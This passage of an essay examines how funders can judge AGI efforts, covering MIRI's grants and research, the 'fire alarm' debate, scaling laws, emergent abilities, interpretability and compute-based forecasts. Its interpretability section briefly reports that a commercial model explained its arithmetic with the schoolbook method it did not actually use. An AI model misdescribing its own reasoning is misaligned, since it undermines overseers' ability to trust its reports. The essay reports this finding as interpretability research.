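Karnofsky's most general complaint was that the institute avoided "feedback loops", meaning goals that it could visibly fail to reach. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a charity can go on for years without finding out that its work is useless. A prestigious award, a commercial success or clear agreement among well-qualified people would each have changed his mind to some extent, even without AGI code. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and accepted much of the criticism, especially about past competence, which Karnofsky counted in the institute's favour.

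These were reasonable things to look at, since organisations that publish little and lose a fifth of their budget to theft probably fail more often than others. But these facts are evidence about the organisation, and would have been the same whether or not Yudkowsky was right that AGI needs a theory of safety first.

### Open Philanthropy grades the theory

In 2013 the institute took its present name and moved to full-time technical research. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, was a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Outsiders could now examine its theorems, and in 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose executive director was Karnofsky, made a serious effort to do so.

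MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were papers or drafts, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of these. The advisers were Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was unpublished and confidential at the time, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy's staff. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their views.

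Most of the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer systems that reason about systems like themselves, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Another paper got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy judged the work as a whole to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

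Most of the advisers also doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built very powerful AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

MIRI had chosen the papers itself. It had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would need far more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, the poor reviews had a likelihood ratio near 1. But then a funder could use theory as an indicator only by relying on the few people who already know the field.

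Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. This was then the largest grant in the institute's history (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy supported MIRI less for its theorems than to recognise that it had described the problem of giving machines the right goals when few others were writing about it, and to bring more people and more varied approaches into the field. It also thought its own assessment of the research might be wrong.

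### Logical induction and the larger grant

Logical induction deals with uncertainty about things that a reasoner could in principle work out. Ordinary probability theory works well for dice, but it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which real reasoners don't. For example, the trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but someone without time to calculate it can only guess. An AGI would face this problem constantly, such as when predicting what another program, or its own future self, will do.

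Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI assigned probabilities to mathematical statements by imagining a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability, so 30 cents means 30%. A slow but reliable program works through the proofs and settles one statement after another. The prices count as reasonable if no trader using an efficient computer program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

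Suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents for shares in statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", for digits that no efficient program can calculate in time. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader can sell 1,000 of these shares for $150 and later pay out about $100. By repeating this, the trader can make as much money as it likes. So a market that nobody can exploit must come to charge about 10 cents before anybody has calculated the digits.

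Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices like this for every mathematical statement. Each day the program considers more possible traders and searches for prices at which they can't gain as a group. The researchers derived many other properties of good reasoning from this one condition, including that the program's beliefs settle down over time and that its beliefs about its own beliefs become more accurate.

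The proof demonstrates understanding in the strict sense, because anyone with the training can check it. But the program is far too slow to be useful, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. The result describes what it could mean to reason well under logical uncertainty, but not how to build a machine that does it.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous yearly rate. One very positive review of logical induction strongly influenced the decision. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy also had other grants in the field by then, so a big one to MIRI would no longer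 look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a more robust case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

One well-qualified reader's opinion can be better evidence than the opinions of several readers who lack the background. How much this review should count depends on how many well-qualified readers had looked at the work. If ten had, and each had a 10% chance of loving a result of little value, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them loved it.

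### The project that "largely failed"

By the time of that grant, MIRI had already shifted much of its effort to an engineering-heavy project that it began in early 2017. The aim was to find new and practical foundations for AI that people could reliably give the right goals. MIRI wanted foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that neural networks use to learn. It kept most of this work secret.

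In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to make it their main work. He was not sure whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

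The statement did not cover logical induction or the rest of Agent Foundations, and some people at MIRI still had hope for the theory behind the failed project. Few groups in this field have said as plainly that their main effort didn't work, and MIRI did so in less than four years. Still, Soares's uncertainty is a problem for anybody who hopes to judge a project by its builders' understanding, because an outside funder has little chance of telling whether the theory was at fault if the people closest to it can't.

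MIRI still had funding in 2020, when it spent slightly over $7.4 million, about four and a half times what it had spent in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a renewal of its support, with another $2,652,500 over two years. Because the grants were for general support, money attracted by a good opinion of logical induction helped pay for a different line of research that outsiders mostly couldn't see.

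The institute's founder had once wanted to build AGI as soon as possible. After some years of looking for a new direction, the institute turned to policy and public outreach to try to get others to slow down, and explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). One supporter welcomed the change in the comments, arguing that if researchers can't speed up work on safety, somebody has to slow the growth of AI's abilities, but wondered whether staff hired for technical skill would be any good at policy.

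In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, giving a personal view, called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency in AI. The employee thought the big research push around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. An employee is likely to be sympathetic to MIRI, and the success described here is influence on other researchers. Nobody at MIRI has yet used the theory to build a safe AGI, which was the point of doing theory first.

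### Can experts see a breakthrough coming?

Yudkowsky also argued against the idea that people will be able to tell when AGI is close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people don't want to look frightened, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He predicted that there would be signs of AGI but no such alarm, and that people would always be able to argue about what the signs meant.

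Eliezer Yudkowsky used flight and nuclear fission to show that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called energy from splitting atoms "moonshine" in 1933. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

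Yudkowsky thinks these experts were reporting how hard the problem felt with the tools they had. It feels about equally hard until somebody sees how to solve it, so an expert may say "fifty years" whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Outsiders are even less able to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed team knows, which outsiders can't see. Tools also improve quickly. He estimated that one computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

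He had also tried a small test at a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles like the one about "it" and the milk in the jug. Scores were then around 50 to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. The prediction had not been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote, but he doubted that the researcher was still as confident in it.

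His other evidence was a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Another group was asked a similar-sounding question about every task, and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. A reader pointed out that the first group had already answered questions about several particular jobs, each harder to automate than the last, and may have given a later date for all occupations to be consistent. That would explain part of the gap, but an estimate that changes by 77 years with the wording is weak evidence even so.

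The historical cases are weaker than they look because Yudkowsky picked experts who turned out to be wrong just before a success. Judging how informative a prediction of "fifty years" is would also require the cases where experts said it and the wait really was long. In a 2017 discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on the forum MetaFilter, a reader pointed to the opposite error, saying that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Fermi's 90% also left a one in ten chance, which is a lot for something that could become a bomb. And the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after Rutherford's remark, so at least one person did see it coming. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody could have known at the time to listen to Szilard.

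Flight and fission also had clear tests. In a Tildes discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reader argued that the Wright brothers knew when they had flown, but that people can't say whether they have already built general intelligence because they have no agreed definition of it. This problem, which has little to do with embarrassment, makes the lack of an alarm more likely.

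*Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) is the most detailed reply to Yudkowsky's essay. Katja Grace, who had led the survey of researchers, agreed with about half of the essay but thought he was wrong about fire alarms, which people often ignore. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, the group stayed in the room while an alarm was ringing. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in England. All of them were in the restaurant, and some may have stayed to finish their meals or pay the bill. According to a reader's summary of Grace's reply, alarms probably help in smaller ways, for example by giving cautious people an excuse to leave.

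Grace mainly argues that people usually respond to danger without any alarm to prompt them. Evidence builds up, a few people risk looking foolish, others find it easier to join them, and concern grows. She thinks embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. If she is right, a funder doesn't have to choose between acting now and waiting for proof, and should keep adjusting as the evidence changes.

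The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is an example of the gradual change she describes. He wrote that a decade earlier, it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well with faster computers and more data. Once they did, he thought honesty required him to take AI's risks more seriously, and many of the researchers he trusted most had moved the same way. They were responding to what the systems could do, such as beating every human at Go without studying any human games.

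## Language models: short programs and little theory

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies had language models that could write fluent text and answer questions years before anyone could explain in detail how the models did it, which is the opposite of the order Yudkowsky wanted. Some prominent computer scientists already count the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals as AGI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a stricter definition in its charter, based on economically valuable work.

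A funder who judged language models by their code and theory would have thought them unpromising. The core program is very short, and there is no accepted explanation of why it works so well. The models' builders have formulas that predict one measure of performance surprisingly well. These formulas are useful to a funder to the extent that the measure reflects ability.

### Training a model on 32,000 names

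Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spent years writing ever smaller language model programs for teaching. His *microgpt*, from February 2026, trains and runs a model in 200 lines of Python. The model learns from about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones. Large models learn in the same way from web pages, books and code.

The program first turns text into numbers by assigning one to each of the 26 letters and to a 27th symbol that marks where a name starts and ends. Researchers call these 27 symbols tokens.

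The model is a long formula with 4,192 adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Given the letters "emm", the formula produces 27 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. One step of the calculation, called attention, determines how much each earlier letter influences the prediction. For example, the "e" in "emma" might affect how likely another vowel is after the second "m".

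The program then measures the model's error on the real next letter, "a". This error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "a". The loss would be zero if the model gave "a" a probability of 100%, and ln 27, or about 3.3, if it gave all 27 tokens the same probability.

Next, the program calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Suppose there were only two parameters, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and the loss were *a* × *b* + *a*, which is 8. Raising *a* by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.004, so the program should lower *a*. The program does this calculation for all 4,192 parameters, moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and goes on to the next name.

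After training on 1,000 names, which takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss is down to about 2.37. This is equivalent to choosing between about 11 equally likely letters instead of 27. To generate a name, the program picks a letter at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces names such as "kamon" and "karia", although nobody wrote rules for what names look like.

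### Where the ability is

The same 200 lines of code produce random letters before training and plausible names afterwards, so the line count can't show whether a model has learned anything.

The count hardly changes with the size of the model either. One line of Karpathy's program sets the width of the network, which is how many numbers represent each token. Changing that setting from 16 to 32 raises the number of parameters from 4,192 to 14,528 without adding a line. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the size of a standard model, leaving out the tables that convert tokens into numbers, as:

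parameters = 12 × layers × width²

Karpathy's model has one layer, which gives 3,072 parameters, and the tables make up the rest. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion. What Karpathy's model learns depends on the data. If somebody replaced the names with a list of cities, the same 200 lines of code would train a model to invent city names.

Karpathy's tiny program is far too slow for serious work. His earlier *nanoGPT* is more practical. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2023), it has about 600 lines of Python. About half define the model and half train it. It can reproduce the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about four days on a machine with eight specialised chips.

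This program relies on PyTorch, a large neural network library that a line count under the COCOMO II rules would exclude. But the 200-line version needs only Python, so PyTorch makes the program faster but isn't the reason it is short.

The basic COCOMO formula for small teams estimates that 600 lines of code take about 1.4 person-months to develop. Webmind had 1,250 times as many lines. The formula estimates about two weeks of work for the 200-line program, which Karpathy describes as the result of a "decade-long obsession" with simplifying language models.

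### What a production system adds

A program that people can chat with needs more code. Karpathy's nanochat, which Willison (2025) describes, uses about 8,000 lines for every stage of training and a web page for talking to the model. For about $100 of rented computing, it produces a model that can hold a barely coherent conversation.

A commercial system differs from this mainly in scale. Its vocabulary has about 100,000 different tokens, most of them words or parts of words. Its builders collect trillions of tokens of text, remove duplicates and discard poor material. The model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and training it can take months on thousands of chips. Other software then has to serve millions of users at once.

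Karpathy says that none of these additions changes the core algorithm. They still take a lot of skill, since a wrong setting can waste millions of dollars of computing, and teams run many small experiments before a large one. Companies publish little of this code, so outsiders can't count it. The fair comparison is therefore between the core of a language model and Webmind's 5,000-line core. Anybody with a laptop can train the core of a language model and see whether the loss falls, whereas Webmind's engineers never reached the stage of teaching theirs.

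### A formula for the loss

Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens, and looked for patterns in the loss. They found that it fell along a smooth curve as compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, increased:

loss = (*C*₀ ÷ compute)^0.050

Here *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The formula assumes that the builders choose the best model size for their compute and have enough text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The table applies the formula to a model with an illustrative loss of 3.0.

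| Compute | Loss | Equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose between |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 3.00 | 20 |
| × 2 | 2.90 | 18 |
| × 10 | 2.67 | 14 |
| × 100 | 2.38 | 11 |
| × 1,000 | 2.12 | 8 |
| × 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 4 or 5 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, points out that doubling either the model size or the amount of training text lowers the loss by only a few percent.

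This understanding is limited. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Physicists later derived the gas law from a theory of how molecules move. The formulas for language models had no such theory behind them. The researchers wrote that they did not have "a solid theoretical understanding" of any of the formulas, and that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

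They also found that the network's design mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, with the number of parameters fixed, raised the loss by only a few percent. The builders of language models could get most of the details roughly right and spend their effort on size, whereas Goertzel's designs depended on getting many specialised parts right and making them work together.

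The formulas could not hold forever, because two of them contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day). At that point, the formula for compute predicted a lower loss than was possible under the formula for data. The researchers expected their predictions to fail by then at the latest, though they thought the figure could be off by a factor of ten.

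### The correction of 2022

Part of the advice was wrong well before that point. Kaplan and his colleagues had advised builders with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as big but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Most large models of the next two years followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, from the AI company DeepMind, had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

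In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in the same proportion as compute increases. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They predicted that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, trained on over four times as much text, would do better for about the same compute. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

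Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the earlier mistake to the schedule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The corrections usually start large and shrink at a rate fixed in advance. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model and measured the loss along the way. A run measured halfway hasn't yet made its fine corrections, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to be that short. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which suggested that extra compute should go mainly to bigger models. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

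Chinchilla's success confirmed a prediction, so it counts as demonstrated understanding, though only of how to divide a training budget. Even that understanding is fairly rough. Two of DeepMind's three methods pointed to a model of about Chinchilla's size, while the third pointed to 40 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, reports that later researchers found the best ratio of text to parameters also depends on the quality of the text.

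The mistake should make people cautious about long extrapolations. A curve that fitted the data over many orders of magnitude led some of the world's best-funded teams to build models about four times too large.

### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

OpenAI made a stricter test of such formulas with GPT-4. Shortly after the training run began, its researchers predicted the final loss from much smaller models, the largest of which had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Their formula was:

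loss = *a* × compute^*b* + *c*

The constant *c* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no amount of knowledge makes every next word predictable. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's final loss lies almost exactly on the curve.

The team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a set called HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

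No earlier case in this history has a forecast this precise. Lenat's number of facts and Goertzel's percentages were rough estimates that people could argue about for decades, while OpenAI predicted a specific figure and learned the result within months. Outsiders can't verify this, because OpenAI has not published the model's size or its training compute.

The same report describes a task on which extrapolation failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have led to a prediction that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

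### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning changed

All these formulas describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text that people have written. By 2026 builders also put a lot of compute into later stages, which the formulas don't cover.

A pretrained model continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions. So its builders train it further on sample conversations, using the same procedure. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. People, another model or a checking program score them, and the training program then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a published run of the $100 nanochat, reinforcement learning raised the share of school maths problems solved from 4.6% to 7.6%.

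In 2023 OpenAI thought that GPT-4's exam results came mostly from pretraining and that the reinforcement learning it then used had made little difference. Reinforcement learning made a larger difference once companies applied it to problems whose answers a program could check, such as those in mathematics and coding. OpenAI used it this way to train o1, released in September 2024, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The company reported that o1's results improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. Other leading companies soon released similar models.

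This makes the pretraining loss a weaker guide to the finished model's abilities. Two models can have the same loss at the end of pretraining and very different abilities after months of practice on checkable problems. A single model's ability also varies with how long users let it reason.

Longer reasoning also changes which model is best to build. A model needs about two calculations per parameter for every token it writes, so a chain of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations with a model of Chinchilla's size and four times as many with one of Gopher's. Hoffmann's formula finds how to reach a given loss with the fewest training calculations, but a company whose customers will generate trillions of tokens may do better with a smaller model that it trains for longer.

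### From loss to abilities

A prediction of the loss is useful to a funder only if somebody knows what a model with that loss can do. Kaplan and his colleagues recognized this problem in 2020, writing that a smoothly falling loss could hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth does not show which new technologies are behind it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of apparent examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit sums right, and accuracy rose sharply at that size. Google's LaMDA models improved at 68 billion parameters.

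GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the main version of a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, and proposed a model of similar size that could use the words on both sides of a gap. This was a reasonable explanation from the people who knew GPT-3 best, but more compute was enough to improve the score. Google later trained a much bigger model, PaLM, without the design change, and it scored clearly above chance.

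In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Giving marks only for completely correct answers therefore makes the improvement look sudden, even though accuracy on each digit rises steadily. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the claim that continuous measures show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance".

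Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some of the jumps were in multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be right in every part. But marking a multiple-choice question right or wrong can also produce a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore measured the probability that models gave to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. It still found that performance stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

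Chance also seems to affect whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to add, with only the random seed changed between runs. The seed sets details such as the starting parameters. The results fell into two clusters rather than around a single average, even on a continuous measure. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it may not know whether a new ability came from the model's size or from a lucky seed.

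By 2026 the dispute had moved towards a compromise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence, but other sharp changes appear in continuous measures and inside the models during training.

The argument about measures matters less to a funder than it may seem, because someone who uses a model to add numbers needs the whole answer to be right. Even if the underlying improvement is smooth, a forecaster has to know which measure to follow and how gains on it translate into useful work.

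That conversion is difficult even for ordinary tests. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 30%. If the three wrong answers get about 23% each, the model is right, but if one of them gets 35%, it is wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives this as the reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict.

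Many tasks don't follow a simple trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 such tasks. Larger models did worse on some of them, and on others the results went up and down, jumped, or showed no pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Accuracy often follows a simple formula in controlled experiments, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), but the trends frequently fail under realistic conditions. They can also look more regular than they should if developers have trained their models on the kind of task in the test.

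However, *Small-Scale Experiments* also describes research in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if they differed in size and design. So loss and ability seem to have a fairly stable link, at least before the later stages of training. But researchers mostly learn which abilities come with a particular loss by training a model that reaches it.

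### Looking inside a trained model

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained model arrives at its answers. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every number in the network and change any of them to see what happens.

One of the most complete explanations researchers have is of a very small model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. During training it first memorised the sums it had seen, then much later began, quite suddenly, to get new ones right. The researchers worked out that it was turning numbers into angles and combining them with rules from trigonometry. When they measured this mechanism directly, they found that it had been growing steadily before the sudden improvement. Someone tracking the mechanism could have predicted the improvement,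 but the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already analysed a finished network.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced parts of the calculation in a commercial model. When they asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal pattern that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. To test this explanation, they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento, as they had predicted. They also found that the model added two-digit numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described the method that children learn at school.

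The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured a small part of what the model was doing. They worked with a simplified copy of the model, which could differ from the original, and analysing a single short prompt could take hours.

Such results show that trained models contain mechanisms people can understand, but they don't yet help much with forecasting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms can change in different patterns, and researchers still can't generally tell which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanisms. A funder in 2019 could not have used these results to choose between projects, because the models that researchers later explained did not exist yet.

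### Sutton's lesson and the remaining distance

The progress that builders made with so little theory fits an argument by Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Chess programs designed around human insight into the game lost to programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves. In a speech recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human voice. Sutton called the lesson bitter because built-in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but later holds back progress.

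Programs that learned from text outperformed Cyc, which fits his argument well. A smaller case of the same kind is that PaLM succeeded at word meanings after GPT-3's builders had blamed the design for GPT-3's difficulty with them.

Computing power and a general method are not enough, though. Logical inference is about as general as a method can be, but Japan's fast inference machines still needed people to supply the knowledge. Sutton's lesson applies to methods that can use extra computing power to get better results through learning or search. Identifying these methods in advance takes some understanding, or at least an experiment like Kaplan's.

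Language models also depend on human knowledge because people wrote the text they are trained on. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens contain much of what Lenat's staff tried to enter by hand, and nobody had to prepare it for a machine. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that language models were a good example of his lesson, since they learn mainly by imitating people rather than from their own experience. The later stages of training are closer to what he recommends, but they begin with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

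A critic could accept everything Sutton says about methods and still object that, without knowing why they work, we can't tell how far they are from AGI. Suppose that some level of loss would be enough for AGI. By Kaplan's formula, reducing the loss by another 20% would take about 87 times the compute, a 30% reduction about 1,250 times, and a 40% reduction about 27,000 times. An error of ten percentage points in the required reduction could therefore throw off the compute estimate by a factor of more than ten. Nobody knows the required reduction to within ten points, or whether any reduction would be enough.

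Sutton's supporters could reply that engineers have often made progress without a theory. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. But they could measure how much water an engine pumped for each load of coal, and they knew how much water was in the mine.

The critic has the stronger argument about how far away artificial general intelligence is, but that argument is no reason to expect progress to stop. A poor understanding of why a method works makes it harder to rule out both near and distant dates. Although neither Sutton's lesson nor scaling laws show when general intelligence will arrive, the lesson gives a funder good reason to prefer a method that keeps improving with more compute over one that depends on hand-written knowledge, and scaling laws can show whether a method has been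 improving in that way.

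## AI companies' spending, revenue and profit

Scaling laws gave money a more direct role in AI than it had in the state programmes of the 1980s. DARPA could pay for chips and engineers, but nobody knew how much machine intelligence another $100 million would add. Language model developers can estimate how far a given amount of compute will lower a model's loss, and they know roughly what that compute costs. So people have started to look for signs of AGI in AI companies' accounts.

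An AI company's spending affects how fast it can progress. Its revenue depends on how useful customers find the models it already sells. Its market value depends on how much investors expect it to earn, and can change by hundreds of billions of dollars in a week even when no model has become better or worse.

### Forecasting AGI from the price of compute

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when someone could first afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Later writers usually treat her work as a forecast of AGI.

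She first estimated how much compute the training would take. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which gave the forecast its name, "biological anchors". Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain. They differed in how far ahead the machine had to plan, since learning to plan for a year should take far more training than learning to plan for a few seconds. Another anchor was all the computation animal brains have done during evolution, because evolution eventually produced human intelligence. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

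She then projected when that much compute would become affordable. Companies can spend more on a training run, hardware can get cheaper, and better algorithms can reach the same result with fewer calculations. Multiplying the rates of these three changes gives the growth in *effective compute*, the amount of calculation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Spending doubles every year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much calculation as it did the year before, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 a year, and the time needed is:

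log(1,000,000) ÷ log(8.4) = about 6.5 years

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years until AGI is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| As above | × 8.4 | 6.5 |
| AGI needs ten times as much compute | × 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Spending stays level instead of doubling | × 4.2 | 9.6 |
| Algorithms improve 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold | × 3.9 | 10.1 |

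A tenfold error in estimating what AGI requires moves the forecast date by only a year, while using the wrong rate of algorithmic progress moves it by more than three and a half years. A forecaster can therefore be quite vague about the requirement and still get a reasonably accurate date if the growth rates are right.

### Why the forecast now looks too late

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By then, most of the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one typically forecast in 2026.

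Alexander thinks she got most of the hard parts right. She expected progress to come mainly from compute, and her projections of spending and hardware prices were close. But she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, whereas data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggest that their efficiency tripled annually. Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023 to let AI speed up AI research, made a similar mistake. Both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch's figures, it grew 10.7-fold.

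The gap in 2020 was roughly twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, closing it takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. (Cotra's own date was later than 22 years away, partly because she expected spending to stop growing so fast at some point.)

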